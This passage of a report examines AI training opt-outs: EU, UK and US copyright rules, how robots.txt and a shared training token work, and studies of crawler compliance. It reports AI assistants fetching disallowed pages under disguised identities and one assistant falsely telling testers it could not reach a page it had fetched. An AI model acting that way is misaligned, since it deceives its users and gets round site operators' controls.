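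The Commission began that process with a consultation that ended on 23 January 2026, two weeks later than planned, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*. It evaluated seven protocols and found strong disagreement, according to CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* CEPIC represents picture agencies, which have an interest in protocols that stay with an image. A workshop followed on 2 June, and the Commission then published a summary of it, CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) reports.

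The final list does not appear to have come out by early December. The Commission plans to review it at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*.

The list of protocols could settle when a developer should have noticed an opt-out, a question courts have answered inconsistently. An illustrator who used a listed protocol would have strong grounds to argue that a developer who signed the code should have noticed it. But the directive requires only an "appropriate" reservation, and a voluntary code cannot narrow which reservations qualify. A developer might therefore follow every listed protocol and still infringe copyright by missing a valid reservation in another form.

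The Commission considers the present opt-out methods inadequate. A study it commissioned on a possible registry found them fragmented and often ineffective, Pinsent Masons reports, and the Commission is preparing to review the directive.

### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before the directive's deadline and never adopted Article 4. Its own exception for computational analysis covers only non-commercial research. A company that copies the lighthouse picture in the UK to train a commercial model therefore needs permission, even if the illustrator has not opted out. A refusal adds little to the illustrator's legal position, because UK law has no general exception to opt out of.

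The government has considered changing this. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, it favoured a broad exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. Parliament then required the government to report on copyright and AI, which it did in March 2026.

Accounts of the report conflict on whether the government still prefers the broad exception. IP Helpdesk's *United Kingdom opts for an opt-out model on copyright and AI* (2026), from a European Commission service, says it does, while other accounts say it no longer does. IP Helpdesk adds that the government considers transparency essential to an effective opt-out, since rightsholders need to know how developers use their works. The report did not itself create an exception, so it matters for what Parliament may do next.

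UK copyright covers only copying done in the UK, which leaves a large gap in the present rule. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over the training of Stable Diffusion. It dropped that part of its claim during the 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. An opt-in rule therefore does little for an illustrator whose pictures are copied onto servers abroad.

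### The United States

US copyright law has no specific exception for text and data mining and no statutory way to opt out of AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a general defence that courts apply case by case. Judges weigh four factors, none of which is the owner's objection: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market or value.

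The Supreme Court considered the effect of a refusal in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew asked to use Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" in a parody, and released its version even though the music publisher refused. The Court held that the refusal did not weigh against fair use, because a fair use needs no permission.

Two federal judges in California applied fair use to generative AI in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training language models on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, and so was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought. He did not extend fair use to the company's permanent library of pirated copies, and Anthropic later settled those claims. Neither the ruling nor the settlement depended on whether an author had objected to training.

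Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors because they had produced too little evidence that training harmed the market for their books. He also wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, since a model could flood the market with competing works. Under his approach, an author who had refused permission would still need evidence of that competition.

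Both judges also rejected the argument that authors' loss of fees for training licences counts as market harm. Chhabria considered it circular, because authors can charge for a use only if the law already gives them control over it. Rightsholders can reply that such licences are now commonly sold, so the loss is real. If higher courts agreed, a refusal backed by a genuine offer to sell licences would have more legal force.

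A federal appeals court has since ruled against an AI developer. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a rival service whose owner, Thomson Reuters, had refused Ross a licence. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The trial judge had ruled the same way, largely because Ross was building a competing product. The appeals court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so developers of chatbots and image generators can still argue that their use of training data is different.

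A refusal may matter more if the fair use defence fails, although it would affect the damages and not whether the developer was liable. Courts can award much higher damages for wilful infringement, and a developer that ignored a clear objection would find it harder to argue that it had infringed innocently.

Site operators have also tried to enforce robots.txt through other laws. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a work. Ziff Davis, which publishes technology and entertainment sites, argued that OpenAI had done this by ignoring its robots.txt files. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025. He compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which does not control access to the lawn. A password or paywall is more likely to qualify, because a program cannot get through just by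 ignoring it.

Computer-crime law has not helped much with public pages either. LinkedIn sent the analytics company hiQ a letter demanding that it stop scraping public profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit concluded that continued scraping was probably not unauthorised access under the federal anti-hacking statute, because anyone could view those pages without logging in. LinkedIn later won a breach-of-contract claim because hiQ had accepted its user agreement. A crawler operator that has never agreed to a site's terms could more easily resist such a claim.

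American courts have also considered cases in which a site operator posted no refusal. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a Nevada judge held that a writer had implicitly licensed Google to show stored copies of his pages, because he knew about a tag that would have stopped Google and chose not to use it. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a New York judge refused to treat the absence of a robots.txt restriction as permission for a commercial news-monitoring service. She objected that this would put the burden of preventing unauthorised use on the copyright owner. The writer in *Field* came close to the deliberate silence that Simmons requires for consent, but a developer that finds no rule in an illustrator's robots.txt file has no evidence that the illustrator chose to leave it out.

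## How robots.txt and the shared training signal work

The newspaper states its refusal in a few lines of a text file called robots.txt. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed the format in 1994, when crawlers were overloading small web servers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a formal version in September 2022 as RFC 9309, the Robots Exclusion Protocol. The protocol has no way to specify what a company may do with a page after fetching it, and most recent work on AI opt-outs tries to add one.

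### Groups, names and the longest match

A crawler that follows the protocol requests `/robots.txt` before it fetches other pages from a site. The file consists of groups. Each group starts with one or more User-agent lines, which name crawlers, followed by Allow and Disallow lines, which usually give the beginning of a path. The crawler follows only the rules in the group that names it. If no group names it, it follows the wildcard group, which has an asterisk in place of a name. If there is no wildcard group, it may fetch everything.

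When more than one rule in a group matches a page, the crawler follows the longest one, regardless of order. If an Allow rule and a Disallow rule are equally long, it should follow the Allow rule. It may access any page that no rule matches.

Suppose the newspaper publishes this file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /archive/

User-agent: *
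Disallow: /drafts/
```

Three crawlers arrive: OpenAI's GPTBot, Common Crawl's CCBot, and one from a data supplier that the newspaper has never heard of. They may fetch the following pages:

| Page | GPTBot | CCBot | Data supplier's crawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/news/bridge` | No | Yes | Yes |
| `/press/logo` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `/archive/ferry` | No | No | Yes |
| `/drafts/budget` | No | Yes | No |

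For GPTBot, `Disallow: /` matches every page on the site. The logo page also matches `Allow: /press/`, whose path is seven characters long instead of one, so GPTBot may fetch that page. ClaudeBot is in the same group, so the same rules apply to it.

The newspaper might be surprised that the CCBot column shows the drafts as open. CCBot has its own group, so the wildcard group that closes the drafts doesn't apply to it. The data supplier's crawler has no group of its own, so the wildcard group applies and closes only the drafts. The newspaper has disallowed OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers, but the bridge article can still reach both companies through Common Crawl or the supplier.

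If a site has no robots.txt file, a crawler may fetch everything. If the server fails when the crawler asks for the file, the crawler must assume the whole site is closed, at least at first. Crawlers may store a copy of the file but should normally check it again within 24 hours. Under RFC 9309, the rules are requests and not a form of access control.

### Names for crawlers and names for uses

GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot are crawlers that give their names when they request a page, so the newspaper can find them in its server logs and configure the server to block them. To refuse them in robots.txt, it has to know each name and add a line whenever another company launches a crawler. Each rule also covers every use of the pages a crawler collects. Disallowing CCBot keeps the article out of AI training sets built from Common Crawl's archive, but also out of academic research that the newspaper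 might welcome.

A Google-Extended rule looks the same in robots.txt, but no crawler has that name. Googlebot fetches the bridge article for Google Search whatever the rule says, so the newspaper will never see Google-Extended in its logs and can't block it at the server. It has to trust Google to follow the rule for a page Google already has.

In a Google video from October 2026, Gary Illyes explained that robots.txt covers crawling, not how anyone uses the content (Southern, 2026, *Google's Illyes*). About a week later, Google backed a second control that puts a statement about use in the same file.

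### One token for AI training

That control came from Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic. On 30 October 2026 he submitted a proposal to the IETF for a policy token that stands for AI training by any company. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support the same day. With the token, the newspaper could write:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

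This group states a preference against training on anything outside the press pages and a preference for training on those pages. As before, the longest matching rule applies. Kelley emphasises in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* that the proposal adds no new directives or grammar. Software that doesn't recognise the token skips the group, as it would skip one for an unfamiliar crawler. Kessler (2026) explains in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* that the token has a double underscore prefix because some software matches names loosely, and the prefix makes an accidental match unlikely.

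Training here means using a work to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model. This excludes grounding and the training of models that only rank or classify pages.

The token also does not control crawling. GPTBot may still fetch the bridge article unless another rule stops it, though a crawler that collects only training data may skip pages it can't use. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* quotes Microsoft's summary: "These settings govern use of content, not crawl access." Phillips (2026) writes in *One Signal, Three Decisions* that a private agreement can override the token, so the newspaper could refuse training in general and still license its articles to one developer.

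The wildcard group does not apply to the `__usage_ai-training` token. A crawler that the file doesn't name falls back on the wildcard rules, as the data supplier's crawler did above, but a developer looking up the token must not use those rules. Even if the newspaper closed its entire site to all crawlers under `User-agent: *`, it would still have stated no preference about training.

There is a reasonable case for ignoring wildcard groups. Site operators wrote them with crawling in mind, often to keep duplicate or unfinished pages out of search engines, and many of these groups allow everything. If they counted, an `Allow: /` line from 2010 would be treated as support for AI training. The drawback is that operators who meant a total block to cover AI have to discover the token and add it.

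A robots.txt file without the token expresses no preference. In *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (2026), Sasson reports Kelley's point that this is true of every robots.txt file already published. Companies choose what to do when they find no preference, and Microsoft's setting allows training by default, according to News Wire's *Google, OpenAI and Microsoft back one AI training opt-out* (2026).

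### When each company starts, and what it will do

By the end of October, none of the four companies had said that its support was live. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, collected the companies' dates from their announcements, Google's crawler documentation and Kelley's message to an IETF mailing list.

| Company | Start | What the token will refuse |
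|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Work had begun by 30 October 2026, with no completion date | Training, as the draft defines it |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027, as it crawls | Training, with a separate setting for grounding |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training and grounding in Gemini |

Some reports go further than Kelley's message about Anthropic. Owen (2026), in *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content*, cites The Verge for the claim that Anthropic already honours the token. Kelley wrote only that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft". According to Sasson, Kelley added that support across the company's services would take time. Anthropic didn't publish its own announcement alongside the others, and ITmedia NEWS's *AI学習への利用拒否をrobots.txtで一括指定へ OpenAIやGoogleなどが対応表明* (2026) describes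 the commitment as one an employee made in his own name. A newspaper that wants to refuse Anthropic now should keep its ClaudeBot rule.

Sources also disagree about when Microsoft will retire two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, which it has accepted as AI opt-outs since 2023. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, gives 1 February 2027, but Microsoft's announcement, which News Wire quotes, gives 1 March. Microsoft starts reading the replacements in February.

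However, some sites will lose the old protection before March. Sasson reports that once Microsoft finds either of its new preferences on a site, it ignores every NoArchive and NoCache tag there. If the newspaper converts only a few pages in February, the rest lose their opt-out. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* that sites still using the old tags can record a temporary grounding preference from 15 December 2026, which expires on 30 September 2027.

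The companies differ most on whether the token applies to grounding. If a site refuses training through the token and doesn't mention Google-Extended, Google will act "as if the publisher had disallowed Google-Extended", according to a post by Google's John Mueller quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026). Google-Extended covers grounding as well as training, so the newspaper would also drop out of Gemini's grounded answers. It could get back in by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but that would apparently let Google train on its articles again. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse one use and allow the other. The AI-written answers in Google Search have a separate control.

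Microsoft lets site operators control training and grounding separately. They can refuse training through the token and set grounding page by page. For each page, they can allow grounding, refuse it, or allow it only in Microsoft's own products and not in the grounding service Microsoft sells to other businesses. Microsoft will also accept a training preference in a page's code, which overrides robots.txt for that page. This could help an illustrator whose website builder lets them edit pages but not the robots.txt file.

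In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI commits to honouring the signal for "foundational" training but does not define that term. TechRadar considers this commitment narrower than the draft. The commitment might leave out fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. OpenAI will also keep its GPTBot controls, but Sasson notes that the company hasn't explained which rule it will follow if a site's GPTBot group and its token group conflict.

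### What the IETF has and hasn't agreed

Kelley's proposal is an individual draft, which anyone can submit and which has no formal standing. The IETF already had a working group on the subject, AI Preferences, whose participants have spent nearly two years on it. Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, reports in Tech Policy Press that the group has adopted two drafts (*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, 2026). The vocabulary draft defines kinds of use, and the attachment draft specifies how to connect a preference to content.

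IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) adds a Content-Usage line to robots.txt, with an optional path and a preference. The newspaper could write `Content-Usage: /archive/ train-ai=n` to refuse training on its archive, while Allow and Disallow would still control crawling. A server could also send the preference in an HTTP header with each page or image file it delivers.

This separates crawling from use more clearly than the token does, because each has its own kind of line. But crawlers need new software to read it, and Google's current parser drops lines it doesn't recognise. Many existing crawlers can already read Kelley's version, which Cooper considers its main advantage. The attachment draft had also lapsed by August 2026, according to Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage*. IETF drafts expire after about six months unless someone submits a new version, so the lapse is a sign of slow progress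 and doesn't mean the group has abandoned the idea.

The group has almost settled its definition of training. Cooper reports that defining search took longer and caused more heated argument, but participants have now provisionally agreed on most of a definition. They still disagree about models using pages to answer questions, which different proposals have called "AI use", "inference" or "grounding".

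This is difficult partly because search engines now place AI-written answers above their links. A newspaper may want only the links, but a search company can argue that the links and answers are one product. The group's definition will determine whether a publisher can accept the links and refuse the answers.

More may be at stake in that argument than in the one about training. News Wire, a small New Zealand site, logged the AI bots that visited it over 11 days in September 2026. OpenAI's training crawler made 36 requests, while ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, made 2,823. One site's log can't establish a general pattern, and a single training visit can have lasting effects, but the figures fit Cooper's view that the industry's attention has moved from training to answering questions.

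Cloudflare didn't wait for the group to agree. In September 2025 it introduced Content Signals, a line in robots.txt with three settings:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no
```

The `search` setting covers links and short excerpts but not AI-written summaries, `ai-input` covers grounding AI answers in a site's content, and `ai-train` covers training and fine-tuning. An operator who leaves out a setting neither grants nor withholds permission for that use. Cloudflare's accompanying text declares any restriction a rights reservation under Article 4 of the EU copyright directive.

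Content Signals lets the newspaper ask for links without AI answers or training, which is probably what it wants. Cloudflare added the signals to the robots.txt files it managed for 3.8 million domains, allowing search and refusing training. It left `ai-input` blank because it did not know what those customers wanted. But the four companies committed in October to Kelley's token, which covers only training, and not to Cloudflare's signals.

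### Objections to the shared token

Cooper thinks the companies missed an opportunity by leaving search out. Google and Microsoft run nearly all web search, so together they could have made it simple for a site to accept search and refuse training. Google says the token gives operators the agreed definition of training now, while discussion continues on the rest of the vocabulary. That is a good reason to omit grounding, on which there is no agreement, but a weaker reason to omit search, since the group has mostly agreed on that definition too.

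Alex Springer, technical lead of the publisher coalition SPUR, objects that large companies backed a draft together before the IETF had reviewed it. Abu-Fadel reports that Springer called this "the antithesis" of standards work. OpenAI says its support is voluntary and promises to adapt as the discussions continue. It argues that one signal saves operators from maintaining separate rules for every provider, and Google adds that publishers, civil society groups and regulators had asked for something like this.

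Adopting the token early gives operators a usable control sooner, but it leaves the working group less free to choose a different one. As Cooper notes, if enough sites adopt the token, it could become the standard in practice whatever the IETF decides.

Springer also complains that the draft permits training unless a publisher opts out. The draft itself assigns no meaning to a missing signal, and the permission comes from the companies' policies and the law where they operate. For an illustrator who has never heard of the token, the effect is the same.

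Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, which sells advertising for independent publishers, called the token "window dressing" because the companies haven't promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl. He still sees some value in it as one control among many.

This is the most serious objection, because the bridge article in the example above reached developers by those routes. The token could help more here than a GPTBot rule, since it refuses a use regardless of who fetched the page. A developer that obtained the article from Common Crawl could check the newspaper's current robots.txt file, or the copy Common Crawl archived at the time of the crawl, and exclude the article before training. But developers have not committed to doing this.

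Many developers have not joined the arrangement. Meta called the shared signal "an important step" but has not committed to honouring it, according to TechRadar. Site operators still have to name these developers' crawlers individually in robots.txt.

### A refusal tied to an address

A robots.txt file applies only to the host that serves it. If the newspaper serves its articles from one host and its photographs from another, it needs a file on each. The same problem can arise with the illustrator's portfolio, because some website builders put a customer's pages on the customer's domain but store the pictures on their own servers. If the illustrator's website builder does this, adding the token to the portfolio's file doesn't cover the address from which a dataset builder would download the lighthouse picture.

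The social platform's file applies to millions of members, and a member who disagrees can't add an exception. A developer also can't tell whose wishes the file expresses. IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from a server, so it isn't evidence of what the creator or rightsholder wants.

The refusal doesn't cover copies on other sites. If the developer discards refused pages before removing duplicates, the aggregator's copy of the bridge article stays in the training data because it is the only one left. The wallpaper site could even add an Allow rule under the token, which would express a preference in favour of training on a picture whose photographer has refused training.

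## Whether crawlers obey, and what blocking adds

The newspaper's robots.txt rules keep the bridge article out of a model only if crawlers read the file and follow it. Published estimates of how often AI bots disobey range from 3% to nearly half. Much of that spread comes from people counting different things.

### What counts as disobedience

Suppose the newspaper closes its `/archive/` pages to every AI bot, and the next day's server log shows four requests for an old ferry article there:

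- GPTBot asks for the page to collect training data. This breaks a rule that OpenAI tells site operators they can use to refuse training.
- OAI-SearchBot asks for it to build ChatGPT's search index. This breaks a rule too, but the purpose is search.
- ChatGPT-User asks for it because somebody asked ChatGPT about the ferry. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply here.
- A program calling itself GPTBot asks for it from a rented server that has nothing to do with OpenAI. Any program can give any name, so the newspaper can expose this impostor only by checking its network address (IP address) against the list OpenAI publishes.

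Only the request from the real GPTBot is clear evidence that OpenAI ignored a training opt-out. Going by crawler names alone would attribute four violations to OpenAI.

Measured compliance also depends on whether violations are counted by request or by bot. If a bot requests 1,000 pages and one of them is disallowed, only 0.1% of its requests are violations, but it still counts as a disobedient bot.

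Companies also never agreed on how to treat robots.txt. The Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical design, held a workshop on AI opt-outs in September 2024 and reported "considerable differences" in how AI crawlers handle the file.

### An experiment with 130 bots

In the most careful test so far, presented at the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference, researchers used their own institution's web logs to follow 130 bots that identified themselves and many anonymous ones for 40 days.

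For the main experiment, the researchers replaced the institution's robots.txt file with three versions in turn, each stricter than the last. The first asked bots to pause between requests, the second closed most of the site, and the third closed all of it. Changing the file let them test whether bots respond to it. An ordinary log can't show this, because a bot that never visits a closed page may have had no interest in it. The researchers also watched sites whose files stayed the same to see how often each bot fetched robots.txt.

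Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Some of the compliance with mild rules was probably accidental, since a bot that visits once an hour can obey a request to pause between visits without reading it, but can obey a total ban only by staying away. An AI opt-out is a ban, so the results for the stricter files better indicate what the newspaper can expect.

Compliance varied widely by type of bot. Bots run by search-optimisation companies complied best, possibly because these companies sell advice on search rankings to the site operators who write robots.txt files. Search engine crawlers were among the worst, and AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt.

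This evidence all comes from one institution, whose site may attract different bots from a newspaper's. The forty days were also split among several versions of the file, which left little time for each, so a bot using a stored copy of the previous version could appear to disobey for a day or so after a change. The results by type cover only bots that identified themselves, which probably comply more often than bots that hide their identity.

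### Fetching a page because somebody asked

Supporters of exempting user-triggered fetchers argue that they stand in for a person. Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* describes the reasoning that such a fetch is more like someone clicking a link than a crawler sweeping a site. Browsers have never checked robots.txt, and few people think they should.

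But a reader who gets a chatbot's summary may not see the advertisements and subscription offers that the newspaper shows to readers who click a link. The fetcher can also open more pages to answer one question than a person would. The exemption also covers a fast-growing share of traffic. Cloudflare found that this kind of crawling grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

The large companies differ on whether user-triggered fetchers should follow robots.txt. PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI removed a statement about following robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User in December 2025. It also reports that in March 2026 Google added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers, which Google says generally ignore the file. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, agrees with OpenAI. Anthropic says that all three of its bots, including Claude-User, follow robots.txt.

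A company's product may not behave as its stated policy says. Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes a test of 12 assistants on one small website. The testers made two secret pages for each assistant, one allowed and one disallowed in robots.txt, and put a different reference number on every page. They pasted the addresses into the chat and asked for a summary and the number. An assistant that returned the right number must have obtained the page, and the server log recorded how.

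ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity left the disallowed page alone. The other nine fetched it.

| Company | Fetcher | Stated policy on robots.txt | Its assistant in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Follows it | Obeyed |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | May not apply | Obeyed |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | May not apply | Obeyed |
| Google | Google-Agent | Generally ignores it | Fetched the page |

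OpenAI and Perplexity therefore behaved better than their policies require, at least on that occasion. Gemini's request used only the name "Google", so a site operator checking logs for AI bots would probably overlook it.

Several others were harder to recognise. Microsoft Copilot's request came through Diffbot, an outside scraping company, and looked like an ordinary Chrome browser. Grok responded to a single prompt by sending requests from 17 IP addresses in countries including France, Mexico and Brazil, all disguised as Mac browsers. Kimi's requests listed their operating system as Windows NT 11.0, which doesn't exist. Mistral's assistant used its real name but fetched the page anyway.

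The test covered one site in one round, and these products change often. Pasting in an address is also the use most like clicking a link, since the user has asked for that exact page. The results don't show that anyone trained on the pages. Still, the assistants did not reliably report what they had fetched. Perplexity told the testers it could not reach a page that, according to the log, it had fetched.

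### TollBit's bypass rates

Most of the widely quoted figures come from TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers and sells them a paywall that charges bots for access. It gains customers if publishers conclude that robots.txt doesn't work. Its data are still worth considering because they come from thousands of sites, but its definitions need careful checking.

TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% at the end of 2024. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reported that the share had reached 30% by the last quarter of 2025, and 42% for ChatGPT-User.

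The bypass rate depends on how many sites have a rule to break as well as on how bots behave, so its ninefold rise in a year does not show that bots became nine times less obedient. In the first half of 2026, 13% of the European sites in TollBit's data disallowed Perplexity-User, compared with 26% of the North American sites. If that fetcher ignored every robots.txt file and visited all sites equally, its bypass rate would be 13% in Europe and 26% in North America, even though it behaved the same way in both. Publishers added many AI rules during 2025, which would have raised the rate even if no bot had changed its behaviour.

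The mix of bots also changed. TollBit's counts of training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while fetches to answer questions rose by about 33%. Companies often claim an exemption for these fetches, so the shift raises the overall rate of noncompliance, but not by enough to explain a doubling on its own. Bots probably did become less likely to obey, but the published totals don't show by how much.

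TollBit found that in Europe in the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified reached addresses that sites had disallowed. PPC Land describes this as a share of fetchers, not of fetches, so it can't be compared with the 30% to show an improvement. TollBit counts every request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy on such requests.

ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot did much of the bypassing. Each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it. The ChatGPT-User result is compatible with the test in which ChatGPT obeyed, because a fetcher that usually obeys could still reach at least one disallowed page on half of the sites over six months. OpenAI's wording, "may not apply", allows for either outcome.

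TollBit also found that crawlers ignored the median European site's rules nearly three times as often as the median North American site's. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* adds that AI bots scraped the median European site four times as much. If "as often" refers to the number of requests, heavier scraping would explain the whole gap.

Even the finding that European sites are scraped more heavily is uncertain. Only 456 of the 3,906 publishers in TollBit's sample are European, and neither Cloudflare nor the security company DataDome sees the same pattern among its own customers. A year earlier, TollBit found that European sites received 27% fewer AI requests than American ones, so either the traffic reversed within a year or the sample changed.

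Known Agents' *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard* claims the opposite, that the vast majority of AI data scrapers follow robots.txt. Known Agents offers a service that keeps robots.txt files up to date, so it has an interest too. The two companies disagree less than it appears, because Known Agents is describing programs that collect data in bulk, while TollBit's worst results are for fetchers that answer questions. A newspaper concerned only about training by the best-known developers can probably expect more obedience than TollBit's totals suggest.

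### A small percentage of a billion

In November 2026, a statistic from the analytics firm ScalePost seemed to show that crawlers rarely check robots.txt. Abu-Fadel reports that crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about 1 billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and that only 0.15% were for robots.txt.

However, 0.15% of 1 billion is 1.5 million. Spread over 30 days and 50 sites, that comes to about 1,000 requests for the file per site per day, or one every minute and a half.

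Crawlers can normally use a stored copy of robots.txt for a day. If each of the four companies ran three crawlers and each crawler checked the file once a day, a site would get 12 requests for it out of about 667,000 total requests that day. Requests for robots.txt could therefore make up as little as 0.002% of the total even if every crawler obeyed the file perfectly. The actual share was about 80 times that.

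ScalePost's figure is an average, so it could include a crawler that never checks the rules alongside others that check constantly. It also doesn't show whether any crawler obeyed the rules it read. Testing that would require comparing the pages each crawler requested with the rules in force at the time.

### Routes that leave the rule unbroken

Even if GPTBot obeys perfectly, the bridge article can still reach OpenAI through other organisations.

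An AI company can get around an opt-out by hiring a scraper. TollBit describes companies such as Firecrawl, Apify and Zyte that fetch pages for customers, and says they sell, in part, the ability to get past anti-bot tools. Others, such as Browserbase, rent out cloud browsers for a customer's AI agent to control. According to TollBit (2026), many scraping vendors don't follow robots.txt by default. Their visits appear in a site's log under the vendor's name or no name, so they aren't attributed to the AI company's own crawler, and a promise about what "our crawlers" do doesn't cover them.

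Nobody outside these companies knows how much training data arrives this way. TollBit's first *State of the Bots* report found that Perplexity still sent visitors to sites that had blocked it, which TollBit took as a sign of hidden scraping. That is possible, but a search product can also link to a page it has never fetched, for instance because another index lists the address.

AI companies can also get articles from copies on other sites, and news publishers have started to restrict access to the copies they know about, including some on sites that serve the public. Techdirt reports that by spring 2026, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves old web pages. Larger publishers had done so earlier because they feared AI companies would take articles from its collection. If the local papers close, part of the local record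 may disappear with them.

Common Crawl has had the most public dispute with publishers. Its crawler follows robots.txt, so publishers object to what its archives already hold. In November 2025 The Atlantic reported that the archives contained large numbers of paywalled articles, and that Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing their work although the archive files showed no sign of deletions.

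With many paywalls, the server sends the full article to every visitor, and a script in the browser then hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, doesn't run the script, so it saves the full text of paywalled articles. Common Crawl replied that its crawler doesn't log in anywhere or try to evade restrictions, and it denied having misled publishers.

Common Crawl has a fair point about paywalls, since these servers send the text to any program that requests it, and a newspaper can prevent that by sending the article only to subscribers. Its position on removals is weaker. The permanent format of the archive files makes deletion hard, but Common Crawl should have said so plainly to publishers that asked for removal.

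Common Crawl's coverage is also growing in places where refusals are less common. European country domains rose from 4.75% of its pages in 2009 to almost 30% in 2026, according to an analysis Digiday cites by Grzegorz Piechota of the news media association INMA.

### Refusing at the server

A site operator can refuse to send pages to crawlers instead of relying on them to follow robots.txt. Many sites use a reverse proxy, a service that receives every request before the site's own server does. The best known is Cloudflare's, which handles requests for more than 20% of web domains. The proxy checks the name a visitor gives, its IP address and its behaviour, then passes the request on, returns an error or sets a test that is hard for a program to pass. Liu et al. (2025) contrast this enforced blocking with voluntary robots.txt rules and note that few sites had adopted such blocking.

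Blocking has since become more common, at least among publishers. In 2026, the scraping company HasData sent requests to about 1,000 popular sites and more than 1,000 news sites, all from the same address in a US data centre. Publisher sites served its program 83.8% of the time when it identified itself as an ordinary browser, but 54.2% of the time when it used GPTBot's name.

Roughly 30% of the publisher sites refused requests labeled as GPTBot but would have served the same machine if it had identified itself as a browser. The real GPTBot may succeed more than 54.2% of the time, because sites that check IP addresses would have refused HasData as an impostor whose address didn't belong to OpenAI.

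Some publishers now refuse every bot they haven't approved. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time use such allowlists, and *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that the Journal began disallowing bots by default in November. A newspaper with an allowlist can refuse a data supplier's crawler without knowing its name, so for that site the opt-out becomes close to an opt-in. However, useful bots are also refused until someone approves them.

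### Cloudflare's defaults

Most small sites will never write an allowlist, so they depend heavily on their provider's default settings. According to PPC Land, a policy Cloudflare announced on 1 July 2026 sorts AI bots by what they do. Search bots index pages to answer questions later, Agent bots act immediately for a person, and Training bots collect material for models. ChatGPT-User is an Agent bot, so a site's operator can block it regardless of OpenAI's position on robots.txt.

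For domains that join on or after 15 September 2026, Cloudflare by default blocks Training and Agent bots on pages with advertisements and allows Search bots everywhere. Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement shows the operator wanted a person to see the page. The illustrator's portfolio has no advertisements, so under this default it stays open to training crawlers unless the illustrator changes the setting.

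Crawlers that serve several purposes are the difficult case. Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI training. Cloudflare found that Googlebot made 4.5% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in 2025, slightly more than all other AI bots combined. The Google-Extended token separates training from search, but only after Google has fetched the page.

A block can't separate search from training when one crawler does both, because it either admits the crawler or doesn't. Under the September rules, Cloudflare applies the strictest setting that fits any of a crawler's purposes. A customer who chose to block Training would therefore also block Googlebot, Bingbot and Apple's Applebot, unless they opted out of the change. Cloudflare wants these companies to run separate crawlers for search and training. Until they do, a newspaper that blocks Training risks losing its place in search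 results, which few newspapers can do without.

Cloudflare is also trying to deal with outsourced scraping. It has proposed that a company fetching pages for a customer name that customer in the request and state how the customer will use the content. If Diffbot did this for Copilot, the newspaper could apply its rule for Microsoft. The scheme depends on honest declarations. If Cloudflare catches a bot lying, though, it can withdraw the bot's "Verified" status, and it blocks bots without that status by default.

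### Perplexity and disguised visitors

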